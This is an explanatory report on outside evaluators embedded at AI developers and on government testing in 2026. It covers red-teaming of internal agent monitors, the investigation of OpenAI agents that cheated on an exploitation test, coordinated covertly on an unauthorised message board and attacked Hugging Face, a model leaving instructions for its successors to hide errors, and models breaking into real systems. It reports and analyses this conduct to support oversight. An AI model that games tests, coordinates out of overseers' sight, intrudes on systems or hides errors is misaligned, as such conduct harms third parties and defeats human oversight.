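The first outsiders to examine frontier developers' systems from the inside had no legal powers and were there by invitation. They came from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that assesses the risks of AI models. One METR employee worked at Anthropic for three weeks in March 2026. Two more went to OpenAI that summer after its agents (AI models that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into another company's systems.

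### Three weeks at Anthropic

Developers increasingly let agents write code and run experiments inside the company, and they use automated monitors to catch agents that misbehave. David Rein of METR looked for weaknesses in some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems. An Anthropic employee started the project, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. *Red teaming Anthropic's internal agent monitoring systems* reports that Anthropic gave Rein substantial access and had staff available to answer questions.

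Rein found several previously unknown weaknesses. Anthropic has since fixed some of them, and METR judged that none severely undermined the company's major claims. That is a good result for three weeks of one person's work. But Rein tested only some of the systems, and no published comparison shows what Anthropic's own staff would have found in the same time. The weaknesses may have come to light because an outsider noticed things that employees had stopped seeing, or simply because someone spent three weeks attacking the systems.

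In October METR published the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI. A METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and also found new weaknesses. Anthropic's monitoring was therefore probably not unusually poor.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. Roughly 30–40% of the target programs were impossible to exploit in the way the test required, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. Some discovered that they could leave messages for each other in a shared internal system. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates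 that about 1,200 agents used this message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were doing this.

According to the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI investigated the incident internally and brought in advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its key findings. It also asked METR and Redwood to examine how the agents had behaved. METR sent Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Redwood sent Ryan Greenblatt.

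On July 29 the three investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions that METR had published the day before as a guide to investigating such incidents. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The agreement left out whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and whether the company's own investigation and fixes were adequate.

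OpenAI also chose the dates the investigation covered, June 26 to July 13. The investigators could not look into the unauthorised message boards its agents had been using in training since May, or the agents' compromise of more of OpenAI's own systems after July 13. The investigators could explain what the agents had done at Hugging Face, but not whether OpenAI should have prevented it, which a regulator would probably have asked first.

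### What the investigators could see

OpenAI originally planned for the investigators to spend two days on site. In their first report, they raised questions about how OpenAI had assembled the data, so OpenAI invited them back for August 5 and 6. In their second report, they pointed out gaps, and they returned on August 15 and 16, for a total of six days.

The investigators could not query the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use the model either, because the company had deactivated it. The investigators also could not search OpenAI's infrastructure for evidence. They worked from what the company gave them, though they could ask for more. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

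The main evidence was a copy of the message board and a set of transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts picked by searching for signs of the break-in. For the third, it used a broader search, which brought the total to about 1,300. To test whether the set was complete, Wijk and colleagues chose 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. The result suggested that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

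Outside evaluators elsewhere could copy this check, because it relies less on the company's word. The inspectors at Davis-Besse had no similar way to test FirstEnergy's cleaning records. The check was not fully independent, though, because OpenAI had also supplied the messages. Before OpenAI copied the board, agents had gained control of the system that held it, so they could have altered some messages, although the investigators thought this unlikely.

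The transcripts were far too long for three people to read in six days, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. The analyst agents wrote well over a thousand pages. One overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about, and described some deceptive conduct too kindly. Greenblatt later wrote that their output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones.

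The investigators noticed no deliberate lies from the analysts, but were not confident they would have caught any. They say they could not have done the work in the time available without AI. The counts of agents and messages are probably more reliable than the account of why agents joined the attack, which depended more on the analysts' interpretation. A model from another developer would have had less in common with the agents it was judging, but OpenAI would be reluctant to send its secrets to a competitor. An openly available model running on OpenAI's own computers would have avoided that problem.

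### Who paid, and what the public could read

METR took no fee from OpenAI but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, worth about $400,000. METR is funded by donations, though AI companies also give it access and computing credits that it uses for evaluations, research and engineering, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work, but it could remove any other information that was not already public. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 quotations in the public version and had the investigators paraphrase others. They also changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response to the company's comments. They stated on the first page that, apart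 from the redactions they had noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

In a footnote to the report, the investigators write that they were aware of the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced their judgement while drafting and negotiating redactions. They stand by their conclusions. Regulatory capture can begin with this kind of concern for a working relationship, and here the concern affected people who had no fee at stake and had spent less than a week in the building.

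Readers on the forum LessWrong raised the same problem in the comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*. One argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could edit it and refuse the investigators access next time. The commenter was right that the investigators depended on OpenAI, but rejecting the label goes too far, since the published version contains plenty that embarrasses the company and describes its own limits. The same commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial freedom of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates air accidents.

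METR's terms have differed considerably between projects. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was subject to a company veto over publication. Two weeks later, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) under better terms.

| METR's publication | Evidence | Company's rights over the text |
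|---|---|---|
| Industry-wide report on risks in February and March 2026 | Information from several developers | No right to approve publication |
| Hugging Face investigation, August 26 | Transcripts, messages and interviews at OpenAI | OpenAI could redact non-public information, but not the scope and terms |
| Review of Anthropic's section on misalignment, October 20 | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Anthropic could redact any part or veto publication, but did neither |
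| Review of Anthropic's section on automated research, November 5 | Internal data and staff interviews over about 11 weeks | Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose this and whether its findings depended on it |

Anthropic used its redaction rights heavily in the November work. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, as writing "We redacted a lot" and reports that he accepted this made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models in mid-July was low, but still published its view that they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public knows about this disagreement but cannot judge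 who was right.

### METR's unfinished investigation at Anthropic

Anthropic had its own incidents, in which its models broke into real companies' systems during security tests. The tests should have had no internet connection, but a configuration mistake gave them one. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that METR would investigate. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. These terms are much broader than OpenAI's in July.

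METR does not appear to have published its findings. Its publications list has no such report among the entries up to November 5, but the list also omits the Hugging Face investigation. The November review of automated research is separate work, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* points out.

Even before the investigation began, having to prepare evidence for METR showed Anthropic that its own first search for incidents had been incomplete. Anthropic had disclosed three incidents on July 30, after searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering material for METR, its staff found transcripts that the search had missed, which led them to a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

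### Testing the case for embedding

Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research institute GovAI, made the case for embedded evaluators in September 2026. They argue that a company can safely show more to an evaluator in its own building than to a remote one. A remote evaluator needs passwords or access keys that work over the internet, and a thief who steals them may also reach the model. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys in March, though the key opened only public models and METR believes the attackers saw nothing sensitive.

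The OpenAI investigation partly supports this argument. OpenAI showed its visitors more than a thousand unedited transcripts, including reasoning that it would not let them publish, but it did not give them access to the main model or its infrastructure. Working on site makes it safer for a company to grant access, but the company still decides whether to do so.

Charnock and colleagues also argue that evaluators need to see live systems. A developer could build a copy for outsiders to test from elsewhere, but it might differ from the real system and would soon be out of date. The best evidence for this comes from Rein's work at Anthropic and the later exercise at OpenAI, which both found weaknesses in monitoring that the companies were using. The Hugging Face investigators examined records of past events, so their work offers little evidence about live systems.

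The case for follow-up questions is stronger. If the investigators had left OpenAI after two days, they would have relied on the 285 transcripts the company had selected. Returning also let them correct mistakes. They had thought a word in many of the messages was the name of a stage in a joint project, and learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name. They could have asked some of these questions by phone, but OpenAI might have been slower to share such sensitive material with people elsewhere.

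Embedded evaluators should also speed up incident investigations, because the contracts and permissions would already exist and the evaluators would know the systems. The attack on Hugging Face ended on July 13, and the outside investigators started 16 days later, on the evening they reached their agreement with OpenAI. At Anthropic, more than a month passed between the first disclosure and the agreement with METR. A standing arrangement might have shortened both delays, but neither company had one when its incident happened, so nobody has tested the claim. Developers have a reason to try it, since OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

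### Protecting the company's secrets

An evaluator inside a developer will learn things unrelated to the assessment, by overhearing conversations or glimpsing someone's screen. Charnock and colleagues suggest precautions already used in other fields: limiting evaluators to the systems they need, giving them company computers, logging what they open and checking what they take away.

A bank inspected by the European Central Bank has to give the inspectors a lockable room and read-only access to its systems. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, sends its inspectors only to agreed points in declared facilities. Each inspector needs the country's consent, and the country can have its own representatives accompany them. In US patent lawsuits, reviewers read a company's source code on a secured computer at a law office. They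 cannot take copies, and the lawyers log every visit.

These precautions would protect an AI developer well, but some would also make the evaluator less useful. Nuclear inspectors can work from agreed points because they know roughly what they need to measure, while an AI evaluator often does not know where problems will appear. Employees are also less likely to speak freely in front of a company escort. Charnock and colleagues list informal remarks, including worries that staff have not raised with management, among the risks to the company. For everyone else, hearing those remarks is one of the best reasons to have an evaluator in the building. The company could also learn from the logs what the evaluator suspects. To prevent this, an independent party could hold the logs and release them only after a suspected leak.

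A waiting period before evaluators could join a competitor would interfere less with the assessment. It would make evaluators safer in this respect than the developer's own employees, who may be able to move straight to a rival.

### Legal risk and staff time

Evaluators may find evidence that a company would rather not have in writing, such as a failure in monitoring that it had publicly promised worked. A court could then order the evaluator to hand over its notes. In 2020 a federal court made the bank Capital One produce a security consultant's report on a data breach. While embedding remains voluntary, a developer can avoid this risk by refusing to let evaluators in.

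Charnock and colleagues think developers mostly have to accept the risk, because evaluations are meant to find faults. An evaluator could promise to warn the company of any demand for its records, where the law allows, and to ask the court to keep sensitive parts confidential. The company could also check a draft for factual mistakes and publish a reply. They also suggest that contracts could let a developer withdraw before the evaluator publishes. This is much harder to defend, because it would let the developer suppress the findings that outsiders most need to see.

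Embedding evaluators also takes time from the people a developer can least spare. The nine OpenAI researchers who helped with the Hugging Face investigation were also dealing with the incident, and others had to assemble new data for each visit. Standard contracts and a single contact person at the company would reduce the work. Shorter visits would too, but two days at OpenAI had already been too short.

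Evaluators are harder to find than money. METR announced in August that it had secured commitments of about $71 million in six months, yet it sent one person to Anthropic in March and two to OpenAI in July. Few other organisations can do this work. METR took part in all of these projects, so a gap in its methods could leave the same problem undetected at both companies.

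## The evaluator programmes that Anthropic and OpenAI set up in late 2026

On September 12, 2026, two months after the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that AI companies should slow down. He wanted every frontier developer to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", as quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*. The evaluators would check that a company followed its stated safety practices, report incidents and assess whether its models behaved as intended. Amodei committed Anthropic to this without waiting for its competitors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same day that OpenAI would follow, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

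"Employee-like" is a vague promise, because a junior engineer and a head of safety see very different things. Charnock and colleagues define the term by comparison with staff who do similar risk assessments, or with senior alignment researchers, who work on making models follow people's intentions.

Anthropic chose a large consultancy within a week and left many of the terms for later. OpenAI took two months and signed narrower agreements with four AI research organisations.

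### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on September 18. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. It will assess the alignment of Anthropic's models, test their safeguards and try to make them misbehave. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) promises access "comparable to an employee's". Evaluators will be able to observe a model during training, follow decisions about how to build and release it, and speak directly to staff. Anthropic also states that it remains responsible for the safety of its models.

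Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation, or at least $400 million a year between them on average, well above what METR's donors have committed. But Anthropic said it was still working out many of the details, so its programme began with a generous description and few settled rules. OpenAI's agreements contain contract terms, so comparing them with Anthropic's promise cannot show that Accenture's people will see more in practice.

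Accenture has a lot of other business with Anthropic, the company it will evaluate. Nine months earlier, Anthropic (2025) had announced a joint business group with a consulting practice built around Claude, its AI model, and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Accenture earns money by helping its clients adopt the models it will evaluate, and Anthropic will also pay it for the evaluations. A damaging report could hurt both sources of income.

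Accenture's other business with the developer could bias its evaluations even if nobody suppressed a finding. Evaluators often face borderline results, and a team with a commercial reason to be lenient may give the developer the benefit of the doubt each time. Gomez and colleagues worried that a hired auditor might hope to sell a developer other services. In Accenture's case, the other business came before the evaluation work.

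On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including the Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter asking that evaluators be "meaningfully independent". The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* lists the letter's minimum conditions: frontier developers should not own or govern an evaluator, the evaluator should have no other significant business with them, and its payment should not depend on its findings. Accenture clearly fails the condition on other business.

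Anthropic conceded part of the criticism, saying that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources" and that it was paying Accenture itself because the work was urgent. This is a reasonable defence of the fee, since no pooled or government fund exists yet, but it does not explain why Anthropic picked a firm that also sells services based on Anthropic's products. Accenture's size may be part of the reason, because a big consultancy can hire and train far more people than METR.

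Anthropic said it would name other evaluators within weeks and that Accenture would do similar work for other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. Other evaluators would reduce the conflict of interest most if they examined some of the same systems as Accenture, as federal and state examiners do when they take turns at the same banks.

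One candidate was METR, which was in talks to take part using its own money. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, doubts that METR is independent, because it has links to people who work at Anthropic or have invested in it. METR says that neither AI companies nor their executives fund it. The field is so small that most people qualified to evaluate a frontier model probably know someone at the company that made it. These personal ties are a weakness, but a reader can allow for them more easily than for a business partnership whose value depends on the model's reputation.

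### The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed

Around the start of October, between Altman's pledge and the first agreements, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR.

OpenAI first said that the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" (*Wall Street Journal*, quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*). The newspaper's sources said that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, and OpenAI said that the misconduct went beyond that. On October 9 OpenAI added that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" which the researchers had not mentioned in public. In the same statement,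 reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns and declined to discuss individual cases.

Korbak and Balesni both say OpenAI linked their dismissals to their contact with evaluators. Korbak wrote that a manager told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done or when, and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reprints. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him in his exit call that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation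 of leaking company secrets, which he denies.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. The two are not entirely incompatible, because someone whose job is to talk to METR can still give it something he had no permission to share. Both sides seem to agree that contact with an outside organisation was involved. If Korbak's description of the meeting is accurate, the remaining colleagues could not learn what he had done wrong, and people who don't know what is forbidden tend to avoid things that are allowed. OpenAI had a legitimate reason to keep the details from the public, but that reason does not justify keeping them from the people it dismissed. Balesni publicly invited the company to write to the three of them directly.

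On October 8, the three published a letter to OpenAI's board members and several of its safety bodies. They urged the company to keep working with outside researchers, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to support open discussion between its safety staff and outsiders. They also warned that their dismissal was discouraging former colleagues from speaking. OpenAI replied that it agreed with their recommendations and was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

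Employees who deal with a regulator are in a stronger position than those who deal with METR. Aircraft makers, for example, are not allowed to stop employees who certify on the FAA's behalf from talking to its staff. METR is a private organisation, so a developer can treat a conversation with it as a leak. An embedded evaluator's most natural contacts are the developer's own safety researchers, and after October they had good reason to want explicit permission before saying much.

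### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI kept METR, though Korbak had feared that the company would use the dismissals as an excuse to drop it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names METR as one of four assessors, along with Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

OpenAI presented the programme partly as a way to meet its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* takes this as an admission that political pressure had forced the company to act. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, finds it plausible that the programme satisfies the accord, but notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge. The omission matters because the accord, as OpenAI describes it, is much easier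 to satisfy than the pledge, since an assessment can be independent even if the assessor sees only a small part of the company.

Apollo has the most ambitious assignment. Six of its researchers will spend four months inside OpenAI looking for what Apollo calls subversion, in which a model covertly works against the controls on itself or on later models. OpenAI has reason to worry about this. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that, while training GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI found the model had begun leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and rule-breaking from users. METR and Redwood had used the same model to analyse the Hugging Face transcripts.

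Apollo will test four claims:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Demanding tests do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
4. If a model did reason about subversion, someone could detect that reasoning.

Apollo can study training data, the rewards a model received and its written reasoning. It can also question checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. That should let it see when a bad behaviour first appeared. The third claim will be the hardest to establish, because Apollo's access covers only agreed models and periods, and finding no subversion there is little evidence about other models or periods.

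METR will examine OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. METR can choose what to investigate within that run, and will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. OpenAI has also provisionally agreed to another test of its internal monitoring, following METR's exercise there in the autumn. In October, METR had proposed much broader access to code and infrastructure, comparable to an employee's and including the training code. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that it had agreed to something "less expansive".

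Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks checking the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task. This is close to an internal auditor's work, since Transluce will mainly judge whether the company's own tests measure what they should.

Goodfire studies the activity inside models to work out what they are doing. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor training runs and fix faults. Goodfire plans to publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz says this looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it strengthens the company's internal safety work and hardly acts as an outside check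 on it.

### The terms beside the recommended ones

Apollo and Transluce have described their conditions in the most detail. The table compares those conditions with the ones Charnock and colleagues recommended two months earlier.

| Term | Charnock and colleagues | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Continuous | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Same as staff doing similar work | Agreed claims, models and periods | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
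| Refusing a request | Only for a specific reason, which the developer explains | On technical, security or intellectual property grounds, but not to hide bad results | OpenAI decides, and Transluce reports what it refused |
| Contact with staff | Relevant staff, as a colleague would have | People OpenAI has approved | People OpenAI has approved |
| Public reports | Detailed, at least every three months | Two | One, covering released models only |
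| Control of the text | Evaluator, with narrow redactions by the developer | Apollo, but OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information | Transluce, but OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information |

OpenAI comes closest to the recommendations on who controls the text. Both evaluators write their own conclusions and can tell readers if redactions affected them. Transluce will also list everything it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Readers of the Hugging Face report could learn what the investigators had been unable to see, but Transluce's list should let readers judge whether OpenAI's refusals follow a pattern.

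The gap is widest on duration. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to work continuously, so that they can follow changes and test whether a repair still holds. They accept periodic reviews, with extra investigations after serious incidents, only as a stopgap. At the current pace of major releases, Apollo's four months will cover roughly one release cycle and Transluce's six weeks less than half of one. A short first visit is sensible when neither side knows what will go wrong, and becomes a problem only if no second visit follows. Transluce and OpenAI have said that they intend to carry out a fuller assessment, with broader access, in early 2027, but they have not settled the details.

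A less conspicuous restriction may matter more. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that it will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but is not allowed to publish any results about such models. The public could therefore read how well OpenAI's tests work on the models it sells, but not on internal models like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI understandably wants to keep competitors from learning what its unreleased models can do. A narrower rule could have barred Transluce from describing a model's abilities but let it publish whether the tests missed dangerous behaviour.

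Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only the computing costs, equipment and office space. This creates much less of a financial conflict of interest than Accenture's arrangement. But OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who comes on site, and can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. Its protocols for the programme also cover disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods. Nuclear inspectors also have to meet a plant's security rules, but the NRC chooses them, and the operator can't reject someone for being difficult. A fair rule for AI would require the developer to give its reasons to a third party whenever it rejected an evaluator.

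The AI Evaluator Forum, which sets standards for outside evaluation of AI, has endorsed embedded assessments and published minimum conditions for making them credible. Transluce will use the Forum's AEF-1 standard to document the conditions it worked under. If other evaluators do the same, readers will be able to compare the terms that different companies set. This was difficult with METR's earlier projects because their terms varied. But documenting a poor condition does not remove it, and no one can oblige a developer to meet the standard.

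### What an employee may tell an evaluator

OpenAI chooses which employees the evaluators may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. If an employee not on the list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees.

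An approved researcher knows that she may talk to Apollo, whereas Korbak only thought he was allowed to talk to METR. But the list also gives everyone else a clear reason to avoid evaluators. The most useful witness is often someone nobody thought to list, such as an engineer who noticed that a monitor had been failing for weeks, and that engineer can no longer mention it to an evaluator over lunch.

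None of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, according to Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale. Such messages show what staff worried about before anyone wrote an official account. Unrestricted access would also expose private conversations and secrets that have nothing to do with safety. OpenAI could avoid most of that exposure by giving evaluators access only to the channels where staff discuss the model or incident under review.

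Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information, a step called attestation, or Apollo can establish it independently.

Suppose an approved researcher says that her team stopped a test early because a release date was close. Apollo could search the records it has for the test's start and end times. If it can settle the matter from those records, it can publish. Otherwise, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm what the researcher said. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can tell readers about the refusal and how it limits the conclusions, but cannot report the researcher's remark.

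The rule has a reasonable purpose, because employees can be mistaken and publishing a rumour would be unfair to the company. Checking a claim against documents is good practice anyway. But when an evaluator requests attestation, OpenAI learns that somebody has been talking about the shortened test. Because the list of approved people is short, the company could probably guess who. An evaluator could hide the source by sending its questions in batches and including some it already knows the answers to. A rule forbidding OpenAI from trying to identify an evaluator's sources would protect them more firmly, and the board's safety committee would hear any complaints.

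### The case against the programme, and OpenAI's reply

Critics mostly accept that the evaluators are capable but object to the conditions they work under. Von Arx told public radio that their access is very narrow and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees at all. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation would not let the company decide most of what investigators examine, or give each investigator different terms. According to Mowshowitz, former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

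Mowshowitz is pleased that the work is happening, with credible partners, when in his view nobody was forcing OpenAI to do it. But he says it does not fulfil Altman's pledge. Transluce, which has good reason to stay on good terms with its host, agrees about the access and writes that it is "not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". Their agreement is strong evidence that OpenAI had delivered less by November than it promised in September.

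The company replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

The point about standards is partly right. Anthropic had said the same in September, and there is no agreed rule for handling internal messages or unreleased models. But by November OpenAI could draw on the recommendations of Charnock and colleagues, METR's own proposals and the NRC's much older rule on inspectors' access to nuclear plants. The lack of an agreed standard explains why OpenAI's terms are untidy and differ between evaluators, but not why they are consistently narrower than what Altman had promised.

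Security is a better argument for starting small. Six people with wide access could leak something valuable, and OpenAI could widen the terms later more easily than it could take back a leaked secret. Transluce's planned second assessment is the best evidence that OpenAI intends to widen them. If the new terms still keep unreleased models out of the public report or restrict evaluators to a list of approved staff, the security argument will look weaker, because OpenAI will by then have had the same people in its offices for weeks.

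### Where a serious finding can go

These evaluators have no legal powers, so their influence is limited to that of the people who hear them. Charnock and colleagues recommend that each developer make a senior employee formally accountable for responding to findings. Serious or unresolved concerns should go to the board or a similar body, which at Anthropic could be the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The developer should also publish which recommendations it will adopt and report on its progress. As the practice matures, an evaluator whose most serious warnings still go unanswered should be able to take them to a government body.

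Transluce has the first part of this route. It takes disagreements about access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives, then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also approach the committee directly. The committee will receive the full report without redactions, which is the strongest term in the agreement because the directors will see an outsider's findings that no executive has edited.

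The board committee may still do nothing with Transluce's findings. Transluce's published terms do not require OpenAI to respond to the report or say which recommendations it rejects, and they provide no way for Transluce to report to a government. Suppose Transluce finds in January that OpenAI's tests miss deception in a model that only OpenAI's staff use. The committee and anyone at OpenAI who read the draft would know, but the public report could not mention the result, and officials would have to learn of it some other way.

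## Government testing of AI models in Britain and the United States

Civil servants at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also test frontier models, often before release. Both bodies rely on developers to hand over the models, and neither can forbid a release. Another part of the US government showed that it had that power in June 2026, when a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to withdraw two models three days after launching them.

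### Two institutes that test by agreement

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024. In February 2025 ministers renamed it and shifted its focus to security threats. They told MPs that it would set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office (Parallel Parliament, 2025). By February 2026 its programme for funding outside alignment research had £27 million, some of it from partners.

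No British law requires a developer to give AISI anything. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in a written answer in October 2025 that the institute works "in voluntary collaboration" with developers (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). It had tested more than 30 models by then. Voluntary access can still be extensive. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic had given government researchers models at several stages of development, versions it never sold, and internal security information.

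Good relations with developers have given Britain access that its neighbours lack. AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026, when the company was restricting access to the model because of its hacking ability. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that, of eight national cyber agencies elsewhere in Europe, only Germany's confirmed that it was discussing the model with Anthropic, and the German agency had not been able to test it.

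CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department. The Biden administration created it in 2023, also under the name AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. Congress has never given it permanent legal standing, as Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports. OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with it in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new ones in May 2026.

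By that time CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities.

### What an objection is worth

Testers who find a fault can report it only to the developer. *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (Haven, 2024) noted that the first US agreements were unpublished and that their announcement set out no consequence for developers who ignored the results. CAISI described the aim of the 2026 agreements as "voluntary product improvements".

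Anthropic has improved its defences in response to government tests, but it can also release a model while a tester's concern is unresolved, as it did with Fable 5 in June 2026. In early testing, AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of uses the safeguards should block. Anthropic disclosed this and released the model, according to InfoQ (2026). The release was defensible because no tester had completed such a jailbreak and Anthropic had other layers of protection, but Anthropic alone decided how much progress towards a jailbreak should stop a release.

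The public often can't tell whether testers objected. In January 2026 Narayan declined to tell an MP which developers had recently given AISI early access, because the government does not give "a running commentary" on its tests (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). In June the Trump administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao's *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (2026)). The following month, however, AISI published a joint assessment with CAISI of Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

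### A voluntary scheme, followed by an order

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on testing advanced models. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects government networks, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Alston & Bird, a law firm, says the decision rests on classified tests of a model's hacking ability. Developers could then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before release, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026).

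The scheme was voluntary, and Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* quotes a clause ruling out its use to create mandatory licensing. Ropes & Gray (2026) called it voluntary "in form", and a former White House staffer argued that it would work as compulsory licensing in practice. Within two weeks the government had blocked a model, but under a different law.

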